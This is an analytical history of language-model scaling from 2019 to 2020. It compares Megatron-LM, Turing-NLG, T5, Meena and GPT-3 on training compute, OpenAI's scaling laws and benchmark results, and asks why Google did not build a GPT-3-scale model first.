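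There was very little evidence of what these models could do without fine-tuning. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict one word, which is close to what it does in training. Microsoft also published a few of Turing-NLG's answers to factual questions and called them "zero shot", by which it meant that the model had no passage to read. The company gave no score for these answers and did not say whether it had already fine-tuned the model on other questions. The best published evidence came from OpenAI's own GPT-2, whose zero-shot results had generally improved over four sizes. But the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

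### How independent were the results?

Suppose a result is three times as likely if the gains from scaling continue as it is if they are running out. Seeing it should triple the odds that the gains continue. A second such result triples the odds again, to nine times the original, but only if it is independent of the first. If the second was bound to follow from the first, the odds stay at three times the original.

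The companies used different hardware, software, text and training tasks, which is a reason to treat their results as independent evidence. NVIDIA and Microsoft trained next-token predictors on GPUs, while Google used its own processors and trained T5 to fill in blanks and Meena to predict replies. A programming error or an odd dataset could produce a misleading trend in one of these projects, but would be very unlikely to produce one in all of them.

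Although Microsoft announced Turing-NLG separately, it adds less evidence than an independent model would, because Microsoft used NVIDIA's code, servers, training settings and type of text. Shoeybi and colleagues describe it as the work of Microsoft researchers in collaboration with NVIDIA. It is best seen as a fourth size in NVIDIA's series, which makes it easy to compare with the other three. But if something in NVIDIA's text or settings happened to favour larger models, Turing-NLG would have benefited too.

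The work on Google's two models also overlapped. The two papers share no author, but Raffel and colleagues thank Noah Fiedel, one of Meena's developers, for comments on theirs, and both teams trained with Adafactor, a method that needs less memory than Adam. This overlap seems minor because the teams measured very different things, so a shared method could hardly explain both results.

All the models were transformers, so they are poor evidence about neural networks in general. This hardly mattered for predicting GPT-3, which was also a transformer.

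Selective publication is harder to judge. A company that had trained a larger model for weeks without better results would have had little reason to announce it. Two disappointing runs did become public, NVIDIA's overfitted model and Google's enlarged BERT, but NVIDIA announced its run as a record and Google published its result together with a remedy. Nobody outside the companies could know how many others there were. The companies' decisions to train large models also weren't independent. Shoeybi and colleagues cited ALBERT and T5 as evidence that larger models were more useful, and Microsoft wrote that it was following a trend. This influence affected which experiments took place more than it affected their results.

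Even independent results support each other only if they test the same claim, and these mostly didn't. The best-corroborated claim was that scores after fine-tuning rise with model size, which Google and NVIDIA had each found in a series of models, with different layouts. The evidence that loss falls with scale came from NVIDIA's two series, one of which Turing-NLG extended, and from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. An earlier paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had also found smooth power laws, in image classifiers as well as language models. Only Meena provided evidence on human ratings.

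### What would each side have predicted?

In the summer of 2019, when GPT-2 was the leading language model, two researchers could have disagreed about how far scaling would go. One might have expected every large increase in size to help, as long as there was enough text and training stayed stable, while the other expected the gains to have nearly run out by a few billion parameters.

| Result | Continued scaling | Early plateau | Outcome |
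|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2.5 to 8.3 billion parameters | Perplexity falls clearly | Perplexity hardly changes | From 12.76 to 10.81 |
| Turing-NLG, 8.3 to 17 billion | Perplexity falls to about 9.8 | Perplexity stays near 10.8 | 10.21 |
| T5, 3 to 11 billion | Most scores rise | Most scores level off | SuperGLUE up 2.5 points, TriviaQA up 6.7, Romanian translation unchanged |
| Meena | Lower perplexity goes with better conversation | The same | A close correlation |

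NVIDIA's series is the strongest evidence against an early plateau, but only in its second version. The overfitted model of August 2019 barely beat GPT-2 on WikiText-103, with a perplexity of 17.41 against 17.48. The researcher who expected a plateau would have taken this as confirmation, while the other would have blamed the shortage of text. Such excuses can make a belief in scaling impossible to refute, because the data or the training always has some flaw. But NVIDIA had named more text as the remedy before retraining the model, and it worked.

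Turing-NLG achieved about 60% of the improvement that a steady power law would have given. The shortfall could mean that progress was slowing toward a plateau, but it could also be because Microsoft stopped training before the learning rate came down.

T5's scores are evidence against a plateau at 3 billion parameters, since most of its records required 11 billion. The slowing gains on SuperGLUE fit both views, because scores have to level off as they approach the maximum. In translation, French BLEU scores rose steadily over the three largest models, from 41.5 to 42.6 to 43.4, while German stayed at about 32 and Romanian at about 28. A shortage of translated sentences is a plausible explanation for the Romanian scores but a less plausible one for the German scores, because T5 had far more translated sentences for German.

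Meena's correlation doesn't help to decide between the two researchers, because both could accept that lower perplexity makes for better conversation. They disagree about how far a larger network can lower perplexity. Some of Meena's progress came from its design. Adiwardana and colleagues reported a perplexity of 10.2 for their largest modified transformer and 10.7 for their largest ordinary one after the same number of steps. They were also surprised to find that a 2.6-billion-parameter model could overfit on 61 billion tokens. As in NVIDIA's first attempt, the amount of text seemed to limit the model before larger size stopped helping.

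Together, the results make a plateau below about 10 billion parameters very unlikely. But someone who expected a plateau at 30 or 50 billion would have predicted the same results as someone who expected scaling to continue.

### From 17 billion to 175 billion parameters

Turing-NLG is 48 times the size of the smallest model in NVIDIA's series, a range of 5.6 doublings. GPT-3 is about 10 times the size of Turing-NLG, or another 3.4 doublings. Predicting GPT-3's performance from these models therefore meant extending the curve by 60% of its observed length, measured in doublings. Google's models were further from GPT-3, which is 16 times the size of the largest T5 and 67 times the size of Meena.

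A rough forecast was still possible. Turing-NLG's perplexity of 10.21 corresponds to a loss of 2.32. If the loss follows a power law with exponent a, then at 175 billion parameters

loss = 2.32 × (175 / 17)^(−a)

Extrapolating with the exponent from the first step in the series, 0.077, gives a loss of 1.94 and a perplexity of 7.0. The exponent from the last step, 0.034, gives a loss of 2.15 and a perplexity of about 8.6. With a complete plateau, perplexity would stay at 10.2. GPT-3's training text included the Wikipedia articles in the test, so OpenAI left that test out and never settled which projection was right.

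The trend on LAMBADA can be checked against GPT-3's later result. If the error rate had kept falling as slowly as it did between the two largest earlier models, a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would have scored about 72%. If it had fallen at the faster rate seen between the two smallest, the score would have been about 79%. GPT-3 scored 76%, in the middle of that range, so the slowdown at Turing-NLG had made progress look closer to its end than it was.

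None of these calculations could have predicted whether GPT-3 would be able to translate a sentence or answer a question after reading a few examples. A lower perplexity doesn't show which tasks have become possible, and by early 2020 no one had published a formula for predicting them.

GPT-3's size was also a surprise. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion, *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*, pointed out that earlier models had followed a steady growth trend and that GPT-3 was far above it. Anyone extending that trend in March 2020 would have expected the next model to be smaller than GPT-3.

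### How researchers read the results at the time

From the start, NVIDIA and Microsoft presented their models as part of a trend. When it announced Megatron-LM, NVIDIA wrote that training the largest model had recently been the best way to advance the field. In the final version of the Megatron paper, from March 2020, Shoeybi and colleagues cited Turing-NLG's better results as a sign of the value of larger models.

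Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows AI research, gave the most enthusiastic outside reading of the evidence. In *January 2020 News* (2020), he suggested that Google should have made Meena much bigger and trained it for far fewer than 164 passes over its data. For about the same compute, Google could have trained a model ten times as large on a tenth of the tokens. Branwen drew this idea from OpenAI's scaling laws. He thought loss was probably a flawed measure ultimately, but that models might still be far from the point where this mattered. He also wondered whether GPT-3 would come next.

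A month later, in *February 2020 News* (2020), Branwen compared Turing-NLG with T5 and Megatron-LM and wrote that it showed "the usual log-linear gains" from adding parameters, meaning that each doubling in size brings the same improvement. That description was too generous to Turing-NLG, because LAMBADA accuracy had risen by 5.9 points per doubling between the two smallest models in the series, then by 2.8, and then by 1.4. It fits T5's steady gains on TriviaQA much better.

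Two contributors to the Alignment Newsletter were more cautious about how far the trend would extend. One, who signed as Nicholas, wrote that OpenAI's scaling laws made him very optimistic about language modelling, but that he would be wary of drawing conclusions about general intelligence or even other narrow fields. The other, Asya, covered the software behind Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model. Its makers said the software could train models with over 100 billion parameters. Asya called it a significant step, but thought people might not use it much until typical models were larger.

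Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was undecided about Meena. In his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, he asked whether a very large curve-fitting exercise could ever match human conversation, and how close it could get (Clark, 2020). He found it curious that such systems were becoming more capable, at least on the surface, with so little hand-written knowledge of language.

The sceptics doubted that the gains were worth the cost, or that benchmark records showed much. Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher with a widely read newsletter, responded to NVIDIA's August model in *Bigger vs. smaller models, powerful vs. dumb models* (2019). He expected models to keep growing, but warned that simply scaling them up did not directly bring significant improvements on tasks. He noted that NVIDIA's model was only slightly better than GPT-2 on WikiText-103 and worse on LAMBADA. This was a fair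 reading of the overfitted run, but the model beat GPT-2 on both tests after NVIDIA retrained it on more text.

In early 2020 Ruder made a different argument, about cost. In *Accelerating science, memorizing vs learning to look things up*, he accepted that T5 could store enough facts to beat earlier systems that looked up documents, and that a larger version might store more. But he thought that adding parameters would soon become "prohibitively expensive". He compared T5 with REALM, a new Google system that learned to search for documents during pre-training and had improved on previous results again. Developers can update the knowledge of a system like REALM by changing the documents, and users can see where an answer came from. Branwen also mentioned REALM, but expected someone to combine it with T5. He and Ruder disagreed mainly about how else the money could be spent, rather than about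 whether scaling worked.

The competition bothered some people. *Bigger is Better*, a summary of Turing-NLG from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likened language modelling to an arms race between big companies, though its main lesson was that more parameters, data and compute are better. The summary was written after a larger model had taken Turing-NLG's record.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on how BERT works, lists more objections to growing models, including computing costs, environmental impact, and the difficulty of comparing designs fairly and reproducing results. The survey first appeared in February 2020, but the passage that names Turing-NLG also names GPT-3, so its wording dates from May or later. The objections about fair comparison and reproducibility applied strongly to these four models. Google released T5's code, training text and parameters, so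 outsiders could check its results, but Google had not released Meena, and Microsoft had not released Turing-NLG.

The survey also argued that existing models made poor use of their parameters. Researchers had removed most of the attention heads from trained transformers with little loss in performance, and BERT-base had beaten BERT-large on subject-verb agreement. These findings are limited evidence against scaling, because a network that works with most of its heads removed may still have needed them during training, and BERT-large has only 340 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model in NVIDIA's series.

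## How did OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter run differ from the others?

OpenAI used about 20 times as much compute for GPT-3 as Microsoft had used for Turing-NLG, but less than three times as much as Google had used for Meena. The bigger difference was how OpenAI divided the compute between model size and training data. GPT-3 trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, and Meena on nearly 4,000. OpenAI based this split on scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020.

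### How much compute did each run take?

The rule of 6 operations per parameter per token gives an estimate of training compute for all five runs, and four of them also have published figures. Shoeybi and colleagues reported the figures for NVIDIA's run. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study led by Google, gives the figures for T5, Meena and GPT-3. Google measured its own runs, and OpenAI supplied the measurements for GPT-3.

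| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Rule (10²² operations) | Published (10²² operations) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 0.8 | 1.2 | 19 |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 157 billion | 1.6 | – | 9 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1.05 trillion | 6.9 | 4.05 | 95 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 15.6 | 11.2 | 3,850 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 31.4 | 31.4 | 1.7 |

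NVIDIA's figure is its cluster's best speed, 15.1 quadrillion operations a second, multiplied by 9.2 days of training. It is about 50% above the rule's estimate, mainly because of a memory-saving method called activation checkpointing. The GPUs discarded most intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputed them when the backward pass needed them. This second forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, for a total of 8, which raises the estimate to 1.04 × 10²² operations and closes more than 60% of the gap. The repeated work doesn't improve the model, so the rule's lower figure better measures how much training the model got.

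The rule overestimates the number of operations for T5 and Meena because only part of an encoder-decoder model processes each token. In T5 that part is about half, so 3 operations per parameter per token is a better estimate than 6. That gives 3.5 × 10²² operations, somewhat below the published 4.05 × 10²². Part of the difference comes from comparing tokens in self-attention, which the rule leaves out. In Meena, the earlier turns of a conversation pass through a single encoder block, and only the reply passes through the 13 decoder blocks. This probably explains why the published figure is 28% below the rule's estimate.

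### Over a third of GPT-3's compute in a small chatbot

Google used 36% as much compute to train Meena as OpenAI used for GPT-3, although Meena has only 1/67 as many parameters. Meena also took nearly three times as much compute as T5-11B and about seven times as much as Turing-NLG. It has the fewest parameters of these models but used the second-most compute.

The gap between Meena and GPT-3 was wider in processor time and electricity. According to Patterson and colleagues, Meena trained on 1,024 of Google's processors for 30 days, and GPT-3 trained on 10,000 NVIDIA V100s for 14.8 days. GPT-3 took nearly five times as many processor-days and 5.5 times as much electricity (1,287 megawatt-hours compared with 232). Google's processors each sustained about 42 trillion operations a second, and the V100s about 25 trillion.

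Even so, Meena's compute would have been enough for a very large model. Suppose Google had spent it at GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters, then

6 × N × 1.7N = 1.12 × 10²³

which gives an N of about 105 billion. Such a model would have been six times the size of Turing-NLG. The calculation assumes that Google could have split a model of this size across its processors without losing much speed. But it makes a simple shortage of compute an unlikely reason for Google not to have trained one.

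Google trained Meena mostly on repeated tokens, because the training set held only 23 tokens per parameter. OpenAI repeated its data much less. It trained GPT-3 on less than half of the filtered web pages it had collected, but went through Wikipedia, which it considered higher in quality, 3.4 times.

Researchers at the time normally trained small models on many tokens. RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model of the same type as BERT, has 355 million parameters and trained on about 2 trillion tokens, by Brown and colleagues' count. They used about the same compute to train a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and wrote that, because of the scaling laws, they were using far fewer tokens than was typical.

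*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, concluded that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, GPT-3 was much too large for its compute and Meena was much too small, while NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model was about right.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

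Kaplan and colleagues trained many decoder-only models on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors, and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Three formulas fitted the results:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

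N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training set, and C the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and doubling the text lowers it by 6%. Doubling the compute lowers it by 3% if the developer divides the compute well between model size and training.

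Another formula covers models that are short of both parameters and text:

loss = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The larger term in the brackets is the main limit. NVIDIA's overfitted model of August 2019 had 8.3 billion parameters, which gives a size term of about 740, and roughly 7.6 billion tokens of training text, which gives a data term of about 2,400. The shortage of text was therefore the larger problem. NVIDIA's later dataset had about 36 billion tokens, which lowers the data term to 500 and the predicted loss from 2.29 to 2.08. These losses can't be compared directly with NVIDIA's, because the training texts differed. But with this formula, a researcher could have seen that the failed run wasn't evidence of a limit on model size.

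The advice to favour size came from the way loss falls during training. With plenty of text, Kaplan and colleagues found, the loss is roughly the sum of two parts:

loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. Doubling the steps removes 41% of the second part, while doubling the parameters removes only 5% of the first. The part that depends on steps therefore soon becomes small, and a larger model is then a better use of compute than more training. By this formula, it is best to stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level that very long training would reach.

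Researchers usually trained until the loss had almost stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with stopping 2% above the final loss, a developer could reach the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth as many steps and 65% less compute. They recommended increasing model size in proportion to compute^0.73 and tokens in proportion to compute^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as many tokens.

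*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exponent for data, 0.095, is larger than the one for size, 0.076. This seems to favour data, but it doesn't contradict the advice on compute, which is about how long to keep training when new text is still available. The data exponent describes what happens when a large model runs out of new text and has to stop before it overfits.

OpenAI followed the advice fairly closely with GPT-3. Compared with Turing-NLG, GPT-3 used 20 times the compute, 10 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. By the fitted formula, the optimal model for GPT-3's compute would be even larger, at roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters depending on the batch size. For Meena's compute, it would be at least 150 billion.

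### Why a formula could justify a tenfold jump

A record result shows that the last increase in size helped, but not how much the next one will. The latest record, Turing-NLG's small gain over Megatron-LM, was also hard to interpret.

OpenAI's formulas were based on a much wider range of model sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, or about 21 doublings. Reaching 175 billion took another 7 doublings, a third of the range already tested, whereas extending the NVIDIA and Microsoft series to that size would have added 60% to its range. One team also chose the text, software and training method for all of OpenAI's models, so differences between companies could not distort the trend.

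The formulas were also more useful for planning than the record results, because they gave a target size, an amount of text and an expected loss before OpenAI committed to an expensive run. Kaplan and colleagues found that they could roughly predict a model's later loss from the early part of its training curve, so a developer could notice a large run falling behind before it used up the budget. With only the record results, a company could have justified training a somewhat larger model, but would have had little basis for choosing 175 billion parameters over 30 billion.

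There were still good reasons for doubt. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of Turing-NLG but 117 times the size of the largest model in OpenAI's study. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no theory to explain their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. Five years later, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it was still unclear why language-model loss follows a power law.

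The formulas even implied that they would eventually fail. They called for training tokens to grow slowly with compute, so at some point there would be too little text to reach the loss predicted from compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though they said the point could be ten times higher or lower. They described it as many orders of magnitude away. Within months, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with 3,640 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of their central estimate.

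The power law relating loss to compute held up to 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues extended the range of compute by a factor of about 100 and found at most a slight departure from the curve. But Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model could do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), a team at Anthropic that included several of GPT-3's developers, later described it as a general property of such models that their loss is predictable but their specific abilities are not.

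### When did OpenAI plan GPT-3?

OpenAI's reasons for training a very large model seem to predate most of the other companies' results. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a similar paper in late September 2019, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had completed their own work before it appeared. OpenAI therefore had its main findings before Google published T5 in October, and months before Meena and Turing-NLG. Of the four models, only Megatron-LM was public by then, and NVIDIA's first version of it had overfitted. The scaling-law paper cites T5, so Kaplan and colleagues were still revising the text in the autumn, but the citation doesn't mean T5 influenced the experiments.

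According to the list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish initially predicted that a giant language model would continue to improve, and they used the scaling laws to guide the choice of model size and data. The list also describes Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up such models.

Dario Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3 and later co-founded Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. It was about AI in general rather than language models. He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would make the date 2018, but either year is before all four rival models. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he said it was GPT-2, in 2019, that gave him confidence in scaling.

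Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said this group had been among the first to recognize scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. He gave these accounts years later, as head of a company founded by members of the same group, and he has an interest in being seen as early. But the footnote and the list of contributions, both from 2020, fit his account.

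The date of the training run is less certain. Patterson and colleagues give only the year, 2020. The web pages in the training set go up to 2019. OpenAI tested whether people could tell real news articles from GPT-3's, and the real ones were published in early 2020, which suggests that OpenAI had finished collecting training text by then. The GPT-3 paper appeared at the end of May.

OpenAI could have started the final run after Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February, since two weeks on 10,000 GPUs would have been enough. OpenAI is much less likely to have started the whole project then, because it also had to prepare the text, write software to split the model, train seven smaller versions and run dozens of tests. Turing-NLG may have encouraged OpenAI or affected the final choice of size, but it probably wasn't the reason OpenAI trained GPT-3.

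Google trained Meena in December 2019, before OpenAI had published its advice on dividing compute between model size and training tokens, so that advice could hardly have influenced Meena.

T5 influenced some details of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues cited the Common Crawl collection used for T5 as a sign of how much text had become available. They also copied T5's settings for generating answers and, for some tasks, its way of turning a question into text. Like NVIDIA, OpenAI split individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, but it also put different layers on different GPUs. Brown and colleagues credit OpenAI staff for the early software.

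### How the GPT-3 paper used the other models

Brown and colleagues gave two reasons to expect few-shot learning to improve with size. The first was the series of larger and larger transformers, including Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG from other companies, which they took as evidence that models improved with size. The second was evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale and correlates with performance on many tasks, which suggested that the improvement would continue.

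"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, doesn't cite Meena. Its chart of training compute leaves out Meena, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, and compares GPT-3 only with BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The largest of those runs, T5-11B, took 382 petaflop/s-days by the paper's estimate, about a tenth of GPT-3's total. Google had come within a factor of three of that total with Meena, which took about 1,300 petaflop/s-days, but a reader of the paper could easily have concluded that nobody else had come within a factor of ten.

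In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues pointed out that doubling model size, from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG, had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. They argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues disagreed in the GPT-3 paper, citing GPT-3's zero-shot score of 76.2% on the same test, 8 points above Turing-NLG.

GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA when its input included examples. The correct answer is always the one word that finishes the passage, but nothing in the ordinary input indicates this, so a language model gives some probability to longer continuations. OpenAI made the task clear by rewriting the test as sentences with a blank and putting several completed ones in the input. Given these examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the zero-shot score of Turing-NLG, which is six times as large. The smallest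 version, however, did almost 20 points worse with examples than without.

Some of the LAMBADA passages were also in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI had tried to remove test material, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. GPT-3 scored 86.0% when given examples on the 57% of passages with no detected overlap, so the overlap made little difference to its score.

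### How few-shot learning changed with size

OpenAI trained eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each, which made it possible to isolate the effect of size. The seven smaller models together took about 14% as much compute as the largest. The SuperGLUE scores below are from the validation set. On the test set, the largest model scored 71.8 when given examples in its prompt.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE, zero-shot | SuperGLUE, 32 examples per task | Two-digit addition, 50 examples |
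|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 50.2 | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 47.4 | 56.2 | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 46.8 | 56.8 | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 60.0 | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 50.1 | 64.3 | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 52.3 | 63.6 | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 66.9 | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 100.0% |

Including examples in the prompt raised the largest model's SuperGLUE score by 15 points and the smallest model's by about 10. Brown and colleagues found that examples also tended to help larger models more in many other tests, and suggested that larger models are better at learning from their input. But few-shot SuperGLUE scores rose more slowly at larger sizes, by an average of about 2.5 points per doubling in size up to 13 billion parameters and about 1.7 points per doubling from there to 175 billion.

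Addition followed a very different pattern. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got most sums wrong, the 13-billion-parameter model got just over half right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got them all right.

Microsoft's announcement of Turing-NLG included no few-shot results, so the closest available guide to how it might have done is the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. That version is somewhat smaller than Turing-NLG but was trained on almost twice as many tokens. If the two were similar, Microsoft already had a model in February 2020 that could pick up simple tasks from examples.

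### Where GPT-3 trailed fine-tuned models

With examples in its input, GPT-3 came close to fine-tuned T5-11B on some SuperGLUE tasks. On COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects, it scored 92.0%, compared with 94.8% for T5-11B. But on RTE, which tests the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 69.0%, compared with 92.5% for T5-11B. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two sentences. Its overall SuperGLUE test score was only 2.8 points above that of fine-tuned BERT-large, a model about 500 times smaller.

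GPT-3 did even worse on reading comprehension. It scored 46.8% on the high-school questions in RACE, where NVIDIA's fine-tuned 3.9-billion-parameter BERT held the record at 90.0%. In translation from English, it trailed T5-11B by 3.5 BLEU points into French and 2.3 into Romanian. Those translation results were respectable, since GPT-3 saw at most 64 translated examples per test and 93% of its training text was English, whereas T5 had trained on large sets of translated sentences.

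On questions without a passage, the results were mixed:

| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 14.6% | 14.4% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 29.9% | 41.5% | 71.2% |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 34.5% | 37.4% | 50.1% |
| T5-11B, extra pre-training and fine-tuning | 36.6% | 44.7% | 60.5% |

The T5 scores are the ones Brown and colleagues quote, and some are slightly higher than those from the earlier T5 experiments. GPT-3 beat both versions of T5 on TriviaQA without seeing any examples, but stayed behind on Natural Questions even with examples. Brown and colleagues suggested that Natural Questions requires very detailed knowledge of Wikipedia, which may have tested the limits of what GPT-3 had stored. The reworded training questions in that test may also have favoured T5, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-3 on the originals.

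These comparisons don't show how good GPT-3 would have been after fine-tuning. OpenAI left fine-tuning for future work because it wanted a model that could do many tasks without it.

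## Why did Google not train such a model first?

By the end of 2019, Google had enough processors to train a dense model with about 100 billion parameters, software that could split the model among them, and a senior researcher who had worked out how much computation the training would take. Yet OpenAI trained such a model first. The most likely reason is that too few people at Google expected the results to justify the expense. How Google allocated its processors made those doubts harder to overcome, and some of the people who wanted enormous models were building sparse ones, which need far less computation. Caution about chatbots explains why the public couldn't use Google's models, but it doesn't explain as well which models Google trained.

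### Shazeer's calculation of 2018

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was already arguing for much larger language models in 2018. He reproduced his slides from that year in his *Hot Chips Keynote* (2025), a lecture at a conference on processors. Researchers kept their models small because they worried about generalization, speed and memory. Shazeer replied that the web offered trillions of words to train on, that a faster computer would solve slow training, and that Google's Mesh-TensorFlow software could split a model among many processors.

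One slide estimates the speed needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in a week:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² operations

6 × 10²² operations / 604,800 seconds ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

The next slide reads "So build a supercomputer."

Google soon had a machine that came close. In December 2019 the company trained Meena with almost twice as many operations as Shazeer's run would have needed. Meena's 1,024 processors together sustained about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and at that speed Shazeer's run would have taken 16 days. Memory was not an obvious obstacle either. The processors had 32 GB each, or about 33 TB in all. At 16 bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up about 1.6 TB, not counting the intermediate results of training.

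Shazeer also estimated in the slides that a model with 1 billion parameters could train on 1 billion tokens in a day on a single Cloud TPU, which cost $1.35 an hour, or about $32 a day. The 100-billion-parameter run needs 10,000 times as many operations, so at the same price per operation it would have cost about $320,000. A large cluster wastes more time on communication, and the final run is only part of a project's cost, but even ten times that amount would have been small for Google.

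Google had also seen that a larger model could write much better. The slides compare two articles about Abraham Lincoln, written by models that had trained on Wikipedia without seeing the real article. The one from a model with 33 million parameters described him as a voodoo activist. The one from a model with 5 billion parameters described him practising law, entering the Illinois House of Representatives and becoming president in March 1861, but wrongly gave his birthplace as Newark, New Jersey. The larger model was more than three times the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

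Shazeer has a reason to present himself as having been right early. He gave the lecture while helping to lead Gemini, Google's current family of models, and a later slide reads "I Told You So." But David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI while it was developing GPT-3, independently remembered him as an advocate of enormous models. In a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, Luan said he had worried every day that Shazeer would build one first, because Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model.

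The 2018 slides don't predict few-shot learning, however. Shazeer cited OpenAI's earlier work for the method, which was to pre-train a model and then fine-tune it on many tasks. Someone at Google who accepted his whole argument could still have expected a 100-billion-parameter model to be only a better starting point for fine-tuning.

### Did Google doubt that scaling would work?

After GPT-3 appeared, Gwern Branwen argued that Google had no secret model of the same kind because its researchers didn't believe in scaling the way OpenAI's leaders did. He described the scaling hypothesis as the idea that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. In his view, OpenAI had to bet on an unpopular idea because it could never beat richer laboratories at their own approach. Google Brain, the research group behind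 the transformer, was, he thought, too practical and too focused on the near term to spend heavily on something so speculative. He believed rivals could afford to copy GPT-3 but lacked the conviction to do it.

Branwen was an outsider who inferred beliefs from publications, and he had favoured the scaling hypothesis for years. His argument is too sweeping if he means nobody senior at Google believed in larger networks. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025), Dean, who led Google's AI research when GPT-3 came out, described an early Google Brain project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. The network was about 50 times as large as earlier ones and improved on the previous best result in a large image-recognition test by 60%. Dean said the result convinced him that Google should keep making networks bigger. In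 the same interview, Shazeer called next-word prediction "AI complete", meaning that a system that did it well enough could do almost anything.

Dean and Shazeer were both leading Gemini at the time and had reason to present Google as a pioneer. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in a talk at Stanford, *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), that the company had "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough after publishing it, and had underinvested in scaling up compute. This admission is more credible than a boast, though Brin had stepped down as president of Google's parent company in December 2019, the month Google trained Meena, and he was describing several years at once.

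Brin also pointed out that Google had long invested in data centres and its own chips, so by underinvestment he must have meant that too little of this capacity went to language models, not that the company had too few processors. Even in 2025 he didn't accept the scaling hypothesis in Branwen's strong form. He told a student that better algorithms had contributed more than scale over the past decade, and likened extra compute to dessert after a main course.

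A researcher could believe in larger networks and still doubt that the next tenfold increase would be worthwhile. Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3's size had surprised him. The results of Meena, Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and others had suggested to him that the gains were starting to slow, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. Branwen was one of the keenest followers of scaling, so it would not be surprising if people at Google had similar doubts. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which Google could easily have paid if it had expected a good result.

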